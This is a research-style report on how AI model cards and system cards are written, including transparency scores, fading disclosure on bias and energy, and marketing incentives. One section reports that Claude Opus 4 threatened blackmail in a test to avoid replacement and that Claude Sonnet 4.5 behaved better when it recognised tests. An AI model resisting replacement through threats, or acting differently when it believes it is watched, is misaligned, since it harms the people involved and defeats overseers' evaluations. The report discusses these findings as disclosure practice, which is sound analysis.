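- Any word that begins with "interact" counts towards problems in how people relate to AI.

A card that advertises "state-of-the-art coding capabilities" would, on that phrase alone, match both of the safety categories whose lists include "capabilities". The results suggest that this happened often, because those two categories had the most matches. Information security matched 288 models, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks matched 256. Harmful bias matched only 183, even though Hugging Face's template has a heading for bias and none for nuclear weapons. It is hard to believe that more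 than half of the most popular models have cards that discuss weapons of mass destruction.

A card can use a keyword in the intended sense and still disclose nothing. The search matches both "We tested for bias and found that the model rates women's CVs lower" and "we have not tested for bias". It can also miss real disclosures, such as a report that a speech recogniser makes twice as many errors with Scottish speakers, if the card contains none of the keywords. The share of cards with useful safety information could therefore be above or below 75.2%, though it is probably much lower. Chae and colleagues themselves criticise safety sections that consist of general warnings.

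Automatic extraction of whole fields has a similar weakness. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran a public tool on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool collects what it finds on a model's page into a machine-readable list. It found training datasets for 39.35% of the models, technical limitations for 16.74% and a safety-risk assessment for 9.76%. Nearly every model had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

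The tool found no intended uses or ethical considerations for any of the 97,940 models. It must have missed the sections on intended use, because other researchers have read such sections in many of the cards. It may well have missed some sections on limitations too. Erfan and colleagues warn that the tool's extraction method may affect which fields appear.

### Why the figures differ

The table below puts the main figures on ethics, risks and limitations next to what each team counted.

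| Study | Sample | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang Oreamuno and colleagues | 378 random cards, July 2022 | A section on ethical considerations | 0.3% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads, 2026 | A limitations field that software could extract | 16.7% |
| *What's documented in AI?* | 32,111 cards, October 2022 | A limitations section, found by keywords | 17.4% |
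| Bhat and colleagues | 132 documents from several sources | Any discussion of bias or ethics | 35% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards, 2025 | At least a mention of bias and fairness | About 60% |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most downloaded models, January 2026 | At least one safety keyword | 75.2% |

The share was generally higher when a card needed to contain less to count. Because the criteria differed, the figures don't show that cards have become more open about risks over time. Nor do the two figures near 17% show that nothing changed between 2022 and 2026, since the later one covers only models with some downloads and comes from a tool that misses things.

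Differences between the samples also explain most of the disagreement about how many models have a card at all. In July 2022, 39.6% of models on the hub had a card that wasn't empty, and in October 42.8% had a card of some kind. (*What's documented in AI?* also gives 44.2% in its text, but 32,111 out of 74,970 is 42.8%.) In 2025 Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67% of all models. Schölzel's figure for models with at least three likes was just under 90%, and among the 500 most downloaded it was 99.6%. These results are compatible because the models without cards are mostly little used. Laufer and colleagues also found that cards were missing far more often for models with no recorded parent or descendants.

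Popular models are more likely to specify a licence. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 159,000 Hugging Face models by Pepe and colleagues, which found that 32% specified a licence and 14% disclosed their training datasets. Among models with more than 100 downloads in 2026, 73% specified a licence, as did 85% of the top 500. The later dates may explain some of the difference from the earlier analysis, but the choice of sample probably explains more.

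### Are popular models better documented?

Researchers generally find that very popular models have better documentation than much less popular ones. In October 2022, the cards of the 100 most downloaded models averaged 521 words, compared with 191 for all cards. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024) reports significantly better documentation for the top 1,000 of the 15,000 most popular models than for the bottom 1,000. However, its measure of completeness favours that result because it looks for five sections identified in the cards of highly popular models. *AdaQE-CG* (2026), which scores cards by how many fields they fill in, also reports that completeness rises with popularity.

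*Learning From the Best* is the largest recent comparison, covering 66,909 models from February 2026. The median card had 451 words among the 10% of models with the most downloads and 234 among the bottom 80%. The groups overlap a great deal, so a random model from the top group has a longer card than a random one from the bottom group only about 65% of the time. Excluding models with fewer than two likes had cut the sample from 967,002 models, so even the bottom 80% had attracted more interest than most models on the hub.

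Two teams found no relationship between a model's downloads and its documentation. Bhat and colleagues compared 20 cards from the 100 most downloaded models with 30 from those ranked 101 to 370 and found no significant difference. Chae and colleagues found that download counts explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of governance-related keywords among their 500 models.

The most likely reason is what statisticians call restriction of range. Among models that are already very popular, the remaining differences in popularity are too small to reveal much. Nearly all of the top 500 have a card, for example, so the sample doesn't capture the biggest difference between popular and obscure models, which is whether they have a card.

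Restriction of range may not be the whole explanation. Judging by the average lengths in *What's documented in AI?*, cards for the models ranked 101 to 500 in 2022 averaged about 387 words, compared with 521 for the top 100, so length differed even near the top. Bhat and colleagues could easily have missed this difference with 20 cards in one group and 30 in the other, especially since their yes-or-no questions gave no extra credit for longer answers. Chae and colleagues had more models, but they counted keywords, which has the problems described above. They also found that the number of keywords depended much more on who had developed the model than on its popularity. Meta's and Google's cards had many keywords, while Qwen's had few. If a company writes all its cards in much the same way, its most and least popular models will have similar cards.

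The other difficulty is that a long or complete card is not necessarily a good one. *Learning From the Best* found that popular models' cards have more code examples and more links to papers and source code. These help someone who wants to run the model, but the 31 features the paper measures do not include whether the card names a limitation. The correlation also doesn't show which came first, since a good card may attract users, or a developer may write one because a model already has them. The team behind the 2022 figures tested the first possibility by adding cards to 42 models, with mixed results. Popular models had better cards than others, but of the 100 most downloaded in October 2022, 61 had no limitations section that the program could find.

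## How have the release documents of large AI companies changed?

Large AI companies usually release a new model with a document of their own design, which many of them call a system card, whether or not the model also has a page on Hugging Face. Some system cards are more than a hundred pages long, whereas Mitchell and colleagues asked for one or two pages in 2019. Much of the extra length covers dangerous behaviour, which the 2019 proposal hardly discussed. Several of the same companies publish less about bias, energy use and training data than they did a few years ago.

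### From model card to system card

Meta introduced the term "system card." In February 2022, Procope, Cheema and colleagues pointed out in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* that a product such as a social media feed combines many models with ordinary software and human reviewers, and that some models take other models' outputs as their inputs. A separate model card for each part would not explain how a post reaches the top of someone's feed. Their system card therefore opens with a diagram of the whole system. Readers can click on a component to open its model card, or follow one example through the system step by step and change it to see how that affects the result.

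This design was better suited to explaining a product to its users than to exposing its faults. The paper's only example was a fictional ranking system, and it left fairness and robustness for later work. It also raised the concern that a detailed card could help attackers, and suggested showing different readers different amounts of information.

OpenAI adopted the name within two months. Its April 2022 system card for the image generator DALL·E 2 acknowledged both model cards and system cards as inspiration, but mostly described the model's risks and the limits OpenAI had placed on its use. OpenAI published a longer system card with GPT-4 in March 2023. It left out Meta's clickable diagram and worked example but kept the idea of describing the safeguards around a model as well as the model itself. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) quotes at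 length a passage from the GPT-4 card in which OpenAI explains that reviewers and automated filters look for misuse, and that it may warn, suspend or ban users who persist. The nine sections of the original model card had no obvious place for such features of a service.

### Inside a long system card

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) is about 120 pages long and has seven main sections.

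| Section | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Introduction | Training data in general terms; how Anthropic decided to release the models |
| Safeguards | How often the models refuse harmful and harmless requests; child safety; bias |
| Agentic safety | Misuse of models that operate a computer; malicious code; prompt injection, in which text that the model reads contains hidden instructions |
| Alignment assessment | Tests for deception, hidden goals and attempts to avoid replacement |
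| Welfare assessment | Signs of preferences or distress in Claude Opus 4 |
| Reward hacking | Cheating on programming tasks, for example with code that passes the tests without solving the problem |
| Responsible Scaling Policy evaluations | Whether the models could help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, or do AI research on their own |

A start-up could learn from the smile detector's card which of its users the model would work poorly for. Most of Anthropic's card deals instead with whether the model was safe to release, which probably matters more to governments and the public than to a company choosing a model for its help desk. Some parts do matter to customers, such as the prompt injection tests for anyone who plans to let a model read incoming email.

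The card is long, but it leaves out some of the basic facts that the original format put first. Wan and colleagues checked what Anthropic had made public about Claude 4 and gave it no points for the properties of its training data or the computing power used in training, and one out of four for basic information about the model.

### Less detail on bias and energy

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, scored what developers had published at the release of 186 models. They looked at seven social impacts: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. For each impact, a report got a score from 0 to 3:

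- 0 if it reported no evaluation;
- 1 for a vague mention, such as a statement that the model can show bias;
- 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, such as a score on a named benchmark;
- 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation and put it in context.

There is no benchmark for environmental and financial costs, so the team looked for details of hardware and resource use. The scale measures detail, not quality, so a badly designed bias test gets a 3 if the developer describes it fully.

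Developers scored 0.77 on average, while third parties, mostly academic researchers, scored 2.64. The sampling method favoured the third parties. Reuel and colleagues searched for published evaluations of each impact, so a paper on bias was included because it evaluated bias, and it could hardly score 0. Developers' release reports scored 0 for every impact they left out, which accounted for two-thirds of their possible scores (873 of 1,302).

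The quarterly figures imply an average of 0.56 for release reports alone, so the 0.77 probably includes reports that developers published later. When a release report did cover an impact, it scored about 1.7 on average. These figures suggest that omitted impacts explain a little over half of the gap between release reports and third-party work, and that less detailed reporting explains the rest. Outsiders can't evaluate everything that developers leave out. The team found no third-party evaluations of labour conditions, since only the developer knows whom it hired and on what terms.

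Sensitive content was the best-covered impact, but half of the release reports had nothing on it. Bias was missing from 67% of the reports, privacy from 83% and labour from 92%. The table below shows how the scores changed. Its yearly figures are averages of the paper's quarterly figures, weighted by the number of models.

| Models released in | Number of models | Bias | Sensitive content | Environment | All seven impacts |
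|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.71 | 0.84 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| January–March 2025 | 14 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| April–June 2025 | 22 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| July–September 2025 | 11 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 0.18 | 0.66 |

Environmental reporting fell furthest. Its average score dropped from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.5 a year later. Reuel and colleagues date the decline to after the third quarter of 2023, but in these raw averages most of it had happened by then. Many developers used to report energy use, so they know how to do it, and in interviews some attributed the lack of reporting to concerns about reputation.

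Newcomers could explain part of the fall, as they could on Hugging Face. The sample has only 17 models from 2022, and academic groups may have made up more of the early releases. These groups scored higher than companies on average (0.77 against 0.56). But newcomers can't explain why individual companies' reports became less detailed. Meta reported on bias in detail for its OPT model and the first two generations of Llama, but only vaguely for its most recent release. The team saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic.

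The rise in the third quarter of 2025 is encouraging, but it is based on 11 models, so a single report that scored 3 on bias would have added 0.27 to that quarter's average. The environment score fell again.

### Has attention moved to dangerous capabilities?

Anthropic averaged 0.51 on this scale, less than DeepSeek's 0.77. Anthropic publishes 120-page system cards, but most of their content earned no points. Reuel and colleagues did not score tests of dangerous capabilities. They also excluded evaluations that companies ran jointly with bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit METR, because these dealt with subjects like biosecurity.

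Companies may therefore have shifted their reporting effort from bias to the risks of weapons and cyberattacks. This would lower their scores even if they published more about safety overall. The length and contents of recent system cards make this plausible. Proving it would take a study that scored both kinds of reporting on the same scale over several years, and none seems to exist.

Even if it is true, one kind of information can't replace the other. A bank that wants a model to draft replies to customers learns little from a biosecurity test and would learn more from knowing whether the replies get worse when the customer writes in non-standard English.

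### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have measured openness more broadly in three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others build on.) The researchers score each company's flagship model on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how the company built the model, what the model can do, and how people use it. A company gets a point for an indicator when it has published specific enough information about it, such as the carbon emissions from training.

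*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies' average transparency score was 37 in October 2023 and 58 in May 2024. In December 2025 it was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. All three sell mainly to other businesses. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14 each.

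The companies published more about their models' capabilities than about their risks. Twelve of the 13 companies disclosed capability evaluations, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Only IBM released the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat its risk evaluation. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

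None of the 13 adequately disclosed train-test overlap, the extent to which a benchmark's questions also appear in the model's training data. A model trained on the questions may do well from memory, so without this figure a reader can't tell how much of a high score reflects ability.

The index is only a rough guide to the quality of release documents. It covers anything a company makes public, including policies and terms of use, as well as its replies to the index team, so a company can gain points without improving its system cards.

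### How much of the 2025 fall is real?

The index's questions, the companies it covered and its method of collecting answers all changed between 2024 and 2025, and each change could have lowered the average. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* mentions the new criteria when it reports the fall, but its title omits that caveat.

The line-up made the largest difference. Five developers from 2024 dropped out, with an average score of about 63, and four newcomers replaced them with an average of about 22. The collection method mattered too. In 2024 every company wrote its own report for the index. Only seven did so in 2025, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. The companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 and the rest averaged 25, partly because writing a report lets a company release information that nobody could otherwise have found. Published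 scores make it possible to hold both factors steady:

| Companies compared | 2024 average | 2025 average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies in each edition (14, then 13) | 58 | 41 | −17 |
| The nine companies in both editions | 55 | 49 | −6 |
| The seven that wrote their own reports both times | 56 | 54 | −2 |

Most of the 17-point drop therefore comes from which companies took part and how they did so. The average change in the last row is small, but the companies differed widely. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while the other five fell, with OpenAI down 14 and Meta down 29.

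The questions also changed. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. Wan and colleagues made several of the others stricter. For example, a company used to get a point for almost any description of its model's capabilities, but now has to list the ones it specifically trained for. Some indicators became easier. Companies now only need to name their five largest data sources of each type, and they can earn a point on energy use by explaining that a cloud provider holds the figures. It's hard to say how much the new questions lowered scores overall, but a company that disclosed as much as before could have lost points.

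The index partly caused the 2024 peak. In the reports they wrote that year, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Subtracting those from the 2024 average of 58 leaves about 41, close to the averages for 2023 and 2025. This calculation is rough because not every new disclosure earned a point and some companies also released new information for the 2025 edition. But it suggests that companies' ordinary publications may have changed little in two years, and that companies disclosed more when they were asked 100 specific questions.

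The share of AI companies that agreed to submit a transparency report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company that declined said its team was too busy. Another said this kind of transparency didn't suit a company that sells to businesses, although the three highest scorers all sell to businesses.

### What companies stopped disclosing

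The strongest evidence of a real decline in disclosure comes from companies that stopped publishing information they once released. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the most open companies in the index, gave the computing power it had used for training (6 × 10²³ operations), the electricity (570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours) and an estimate of the carbon emissions. In 2025 it gave none of these figures for its new model, and wrote that its cloud providers have "active sustainability and carbon offset programs". This is one of the clearest documented cases of promotional language replacing disclosure, because the old figures could have put off customers and the new sentence would be just as true if the model had used ten times the energy.

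OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. Its system card for the o3 model also has much less on how the company enforces its usage policies than the GPT-4 card did. Meta's technical report for Llama 2 listed the kinds of request the model should treat as risky, such as criminal activity and unqualified medical advice. Wan and colleagues found nothing comparable for Llama 4, which had no technical report. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such losses are. IBM and Writer, by contrast, disclosed more than they had before.

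Some statements combine disclosure with promotion. Meta's model card for Llama 4 puts the emissions from training at 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, based on the electricity grids where the work took place. It also reports 0 tons under "market-based" accounting, on the grounds that Meta matches all its electricity use with clean and renewable energy. Both numbers follow recognised methods, and because Meta published both, readers can judge how much weight to give the zero. Few other large companies gave any figure for training emissions.

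Companies now admit more often that they are withholding information. Amazon acknowledged this for 33 of the index's 100 indicators and Google for 30, sometimes giving reasons, such as the risk that attackers could tamper with a data source if they knew about it. Anthropic gave the same sentence about proprietary information for 27 indicators. Even a stock refusal helps a little, since it shows that the gap is deliberate. But these admissions are in the index's reports, so a deployer who reads only the system card will not see them.

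### Evidence from 2026

The Stanford team doesn't appear to have published a 2026 edition of the index. The closest substitute is *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for the public sector, which assessed the documentation of 39 models from 13 providers in June 2026. It used 21 questions based on the European Union's AI Act, worth up to 42 points in total. Scores ranged from 18 to 38, with a mean of 26.9 (64%). Apertus 70B, which Swiss AI designed with the AI Act in mind, scored highest.

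The 64% doesn't show a recovery from the index's 41, because the two used different questions. The assessment also scored individual models, many of them small or more than a year old, while the index scores one flagship model per company. Downloadable models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemma, filled the top ten, so the figures don't describe the leading commercial products very well.

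Some information may also be going to fewer readers. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which tracks 13 organisations, warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct companies to disclose information privately. If so, a regulator could know more about a model than before while the public documents contain less, which would not help a small company that wants to build on the model.

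### Cards that came late or not at all

A deployer needs the documentation when it chooses a model, which is often in the first days after release. Journalists reported several major launches in 2025 at which there was nothing to read:

- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) carried the company's explanation that the release was experimental. The card followed about three weeks after the launch.
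- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and told TechCrunch that there would be no system card because it was "not a frontier model", as *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) recounts.
- xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, which Fortune covered at the time. The company published a model card in August.

Google's and OpenAI's explanations are both partly reasonable, since a company may reasonably hold back a full report until it has finished testing, and a model weaker than its predecessors probably adds little of the danger that system cards now concentrate on. But people were already using the experimental Gemini, and OpenAI had built GPT-4.1 for software developers, the readers for whom Mitchell and colleagues had designed the model card. OpenAI's decision makes sense if the purpose of system cards is to show that a powerful new model won't cause a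 catastrophe, but not if it is to tell deployers what they are getting, because that requires a card for every model.

These cases attracted attention because people had come to expect a card. They don't show whether late cards became more common, but a count of launches and publication dates would settle that fairly easily. For xAI, there is at least some evidence beyond one launch, since Reuel and colleagues scored its three models 0 on all seven social impacts.

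### Findings that count against the developer

Some system cards also contain findings that a marketing department would have left out. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a test in which the model, acting as an assistant at a fictional company, learns from emails that it is about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs, even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values. The card explains that Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model few other options. Newspapers around the world still reported that Anthropic's new product resorted to blackmail, as the company could have predicted.

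Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) reports that the model recognised many of the alignment tests as tests, sometimes explicitly, and generally behaved unusually well once it had done so. This matters for interpreting the card's own alignment results.

Findings like these easily pass one of the two tests for disclosure, because they could have turned out better for the company. They do less well on the other test, because an outsider usually can't repeat the experiment from the card alone. Readers mostly have to trust the company's account, though a company has little reason to invent bad news about itself.

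Such candour may also harm a company less than it seems, because a story about a scheming model can make the model sound impressively capable. Admitting that a model performs worse for some groups of customers has no such benefit, and this is the kind of reporting that has declined.

Still, these system cards are more than marketing documents with some safety language added. Claude Sonnet 4.5's card discloses that the model can recognise when it is being tested, which is hard to explain as an attempt to sell it. A model that recognises a test may behave better there than in actual use, so the disclosure gives readers a reason to doubt the card's favourable results.

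## Why would authors write to attract users and not to inform them?

Authors have a reason to make a model card attractive if attractive cards bring in users, and a reason to leave out bad news if readers don't penalize them for the omission. There is little evidence that cards bring in users. How readers respond to missing information is better studied, but mostly outside AI.

### Do better cards bring more downloads?

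*What's documented in AI?* appears to contain the only published experiment on this question. In November 2022, its team picked 42 of the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, all of which had no card or one of at most 100 words. A co-author who worked at Hugging Face wrote a detailed card for each model. The cards averaged 597 words and took about 40 minutes each. The team uploaded 26 cards in one week and the other 16 the next, then compared each model's average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after.

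Downloads rise and fall for many reasons unrelated to the cards, so the team also followed 92 similar models that got no new card. This design, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change among those models from the change among the models with new cards over the same period. If downloads grow 10% in the group with new cards and 4% in the other, the estimated effect of the cards is 6 percentage points. This only works if both groups would have changed by the same percentage without the new cards. The team divided each model's downloads by that model's own earlier average so that a few very popular models would not dominate the result.

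In the batch of 16, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval: 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly. But in the batch of 26, downloads rose by 2.2% and those of the comparison models by 2.4%, so the cards had no visible effect.

The team suggests that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the larger batch, because people download less over the holiday. But Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads. The comparison models went through the same holiday and still gained 2.4%, and the design subtracts any slump that affects all the models.

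Downloads rose by about 12% on average across all 42 models, and roughly nine-tenths of that rise came from the smaller batch. That batch had only 16 models, so a single model whose downloads doubled would add six points to the batch's average. The team does not report choosing at random which eligible models received cards, and it calls for larger, randomised studies. If it happened to choose models that were already gaining attention, their downloads would have risen anyway.

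Even a firm result would show only that a full card attracts more users than an almost empty one. The experiment didn't vary what the cards contained, so it doesn't show whether readers came for the instructions, or whether a frank list of faults would have discouraged them. Nobody seems to have tested that, although it would be fairly easy to add a real limitations section to half of a set of cards and compare downloads.

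### What popular cards have in common

*Learning From the Best* addresses how an author can make a model more popular. Popularity leads to more popularity to some extent, because visitors to Hugging Face can sort models by downloads or likes, which makes the top models easier to find. The cards of popular and unpopular models differ in length, code examples and links, whether popularity is measured by downloads or by likes. When models were ranked by likes, the median card had 483 words in the popular group and 240 in the unpopular one.

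The team also trained a program to predict from such features whether a model was popular. Given one popular and one unpopular model at random, it rated the popular one higher about 86% of the time when popularity was measured by downloads. Card length was the most useful feature, but it was one of many, and shuffling the lengths among the models lowered the program's score by only 3.5 percentage points.

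Based on these results, the paper recommends that authors include code that readers can run, links to the research paper and source code, a ready-made citation and complete metadata. It also suggests a short paragraph on limitations or intended use, but this advice comes from a reading of 18 popular cards, not from the main analysis, which could not distinguish warnings from praise.

None of this advice would make a card worse, and a code example helps deployers. But an author who wants downloads and has only an hour would probably spend it on the example and the links, since nobody has shown that a limitations section increases downloads.

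The paper states that its results are not causal. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* reports a similar finding but suggests that a model may instead become popular because it performs well and gain documentation only afterwards. Schölzel's finding that authors rarely revise a finished card makes this less likely for most models. But a company that expects a launch to succeed will put more work into the card from the start, and a famous name attracts downloads whatever the card contains.

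Some evidence suggests that the publisher matters. When *Learning From the Best* trained its program on one kind of publisher, such as companies, and tested it on another, such as universities, the program's success rate for downloads fell from about 85% to 68% on average. Some of the patterns that seem to make a model popular may therefore only reflect how particular kinds of publisher lay out their pages.

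Authors who believe that a card attracts users have a reason to write it for that purpose, even without proof. Hugging Face encourages this belief in its release checklist, where it promises more visibility.

### What vendors and developers say about their motives

The most direct evidence that authors treat documentation as advertising comes from the "AI FactSheet", a form similar to a model card. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, asks companies that sell AI to the public sector to answer the form's 23 open-ended questions, an idea based partly on IBM's FactSheets. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, and examined 39 completed forms.

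The vendors often described the form as a showcase. One wanted to show how its product differed from the competition, and another hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. The coalition publishes many of the completed forms in a searchable registry, so a form may be the first thing a potential customer sees. Some answers were promotional, such as one vendor's claim that its product would "revolutionize government operations". Vendors were asked how well their systems perform, but 21 of the 39 gave no results, and 18 of those 21 mentioned a way of measuring performance without giving a number. Another vendor answered with a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", which matters to a busy office but doesn't measure how many mistakes the reports contain.

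Buyers were partly responsible. A finance specialist in a small city wanted to know how a product would solve their problem and had no interest in how it worked. A vendor writing for that reader will naturally describe benefits.

Wanting to win customers did not always make vendors disclose less. Sixteen of the 39 forms got full marks for explaining what the tool is for and where its use is limited, which helps a sale by ruling out bad matches early. One vendor had found that sharing more with state and local governments led to better opportunities. Most of what vendors left out was about training data and test results, where an honest answer is more likely to raise doubts.

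Reuel and colleagues asked similar questions about AI models themselves. In the autumn of 2025 they interviewed ten people with experience of testing or governing models: five at companies, two at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil society organisation. The sample is small, and it probably leans towards people who care about social impacts because the researchers found interviewees through their own professional contacts.

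An interviewee who designs models at a company said such tests often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person called bias a lower priority at the moment and, given the political climate, "something we downplay". Another company employee called the environment a touchy subject and said companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad. A university researcher said that companies already treat toxic output as a risk to their reputation, but that bias and unequal performance fit less well into their risk management. This would explain why sensitive content was the best-covered impact in the release reports the team scored.

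These interviewees described selective omission more than promotion. A developer that tests only what helps adoption can give readers too favourable a picture even if it never boasts.

### Why silence should give a seller away

Economists have a well-known argument that this strategy should fail. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in a separate article the same year, argued that careful buyers will treat silence as bad news, which will push nearly every seller to disclose information.

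Suppose model quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own model's quality and can prove it or say nothing, but cannot lie. Each developer wants readers to think as highly of its model as possible.

1. At first, readers assume that a silent developer's model is average, which means 50.
2. Every developer with a model above 50 now gains by speaking, because silence makes its model look worse than it is.
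3. Only models between 0 and 50 are left among the silent, so their average is 25, and readers lower their guess to match.
4. Developers between 25 and 50 now gain by speaking, and the average of the silent falls to 12.5.

The average halves each time. After seven rounds, only developers below 0.8 are still silent, and eventually only the very worst have anything to gain from silence. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked for model cards, nobody would need to require a limitations section, because readers would assume the worst about any card without one.

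The argument depends on several conditions, most of which model cards don't meet. Claims are hard to prove, because a reader can check a test result only if the developer also supplies the data, the code and the exact settings. The argument also assumes that developers can't make empty claims, but anyone can write "high accuracy" on a card. If the developer of a weak model can use those words just as easily, the developer of a strong one gains nothing from them. Readers must also notice what is missing, which is hard when a card could report hundreds of tests and no card reports them all.

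The table extends the example to show how much these problems matter. In it, a developer's reward is the quality readers believe its model has, minus any cost of proving it.

| Change to the example | Developers who stay silent |
|---|---|
| None | Only the very worst |
| Proving quality costs the equivalent of 10 points | Those below 20 |
| Proving quality costs the equivalent of 30 points | Those below 60 |
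| Half of readers assume that a silent developer is average | Those below 33 |
| A cost of 10 points, and half of readers assume the average | Those below 47 |

If disclosing takes away 10 points, for example, a developer of quality 20 ends up with 10. The silent developers, spread between 0 and 20, also average 10, so this developer does equally well either way, and those below 20 do better by staying silent. When half of readers assume that silent developers are average, they guess 50 for a silent developer and the other half guess about 17, which averages 33. Unravelling still happens in these cases but stops early, and the developers that remain silent are the ones whose faults a deployer most needs to know about.

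### How readers treat silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested the argument in a laboratory with 324 people, most of them undergraduates. In each of 45 rounds, a computer gave one player, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5. The sender could either report the true number to the other player, the receiver, or leave the receiver's screen blank. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses and senders earned more for high ones, so a sender with a low number would have liked to hide it.

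In theory, only senders with a 1 should stay silent. Senders reported a 4 or 5 about 95% of the time, but a 2 only 44.5% of the time and a 1 only 11.0%. Hiding a 2 was sensible, because receivers who got no feedback guessed about 2.25 on average when they saw a blank screen. They knew that senders hid their 1s but underestimated how often senders revealed a 2 or 3, so their guesses were too high.

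Receivers became more suspicious when the experimenters told them the true number after every round. Their average guess when senders stayed silent fell to 1.90, and behaviour eventually matched the theory. Letting people play both roles made little difference, and many who hid low numbers as senders were still too trusting as receivers. Showing overall figures late in the session on how often senders had revealed each number did not bring full disclosure either.

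Deployers get very little of the feedback that worked in the laboratory. A company may choose a model only a few times a year. If the model card does not mention that the model works poorly for some group of customers, the company may find out months later or never, because those customers may stop using the product. Silence was also unusually easy to spot in the laboratory, because there was only one number to report, withholding it left a blank space, and the sender always knew it. A missing bias test is harder to notice in a long model card, where it leaves no blank space.

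Companies that choose models professionally should be more suspicious than undergraduates, so the effect may not be as large among them. But professional markets show the same pattern. Jin and colleagues cite research finding that business schools with lower rankings were less likely to display them on their websites, and they note that most restaurants do not post their hygiene grades unless the law requires it. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), which compares openness in AI with openness in computer security, argues that users of both find the technology hard to understand and so appear to demand little transparency. If buyers don't ask for information, a developer loses few of them by not disclosing it.

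### Reasons that have nothing to do with marketing

A model card may also contain little information for innocent reasons, several of which are convincing for only some parts of a card.

The most ordinary reason is lack of time. Mamirov and colleagues point out that companies in a hurry to release a model treat documentation as secondary, and that a good card needs contributions from engineers, safety staff and communications staff, who usually work separately. This separation could also give a card a promotional tone without anyone intending to hide anything. A Hugging Face employee needed 40 minutes per card, which suggests that writing down what is already known takes little time, at least for someone with practice. Running new tests takes far longer, and one of the non-profit interviewees in the study by Reuel and colleagues mentioned a shortage of research staff to do it.

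Time pressure would also explain why some results come out late. OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 about a year and a half after releasing the model. Reuel and colleagues found that reports published after a model's release tended to be more thorough than those published with it, though they had few late reports to compare. By the time a late report appears, many deployers will already have chosen a model.

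Sometimes no good test exists. Interviewees said that bias depends heavily on context and complained that most kinds of social impact lack meaningful evaluations. This is a fair reason not to publish a bias score, but a developer can still say in one sentence that it has not tested for bias. The lack of good tests is also a weak excuse for not reporting energy use, since many developers used to report it. However, one interviewee noted that some providers of computing power won't reveal where their data centres are, which makes the environmental impact harder to estimate.

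Other developers don't describe the training data because they don't know what it contains. Many of the vendors that Kuehnert and colleagues studied had built their products on another company's model, such as GPT-4, and had no access to information about its training data. Many people who fine-tune a model on Hugging Face also lack this information. They can still report how the finished version performs, because they can test it themselves.

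Legal risk mainly affects what developers disclose about data. In *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), some companies said they withheld details of their training data partly because of legal exposure, and details of the model partly to protect trade secrets. A developer that lists its sources may give evidence to anyone who wants to sue it over copyright. That worry is understandable while the law is unsettled, but a company that knows it used material unlawfully has the same reason to withhold its sources. Vendors to US governments also worry that competitors could use public records laws to obtain whatever they write down.

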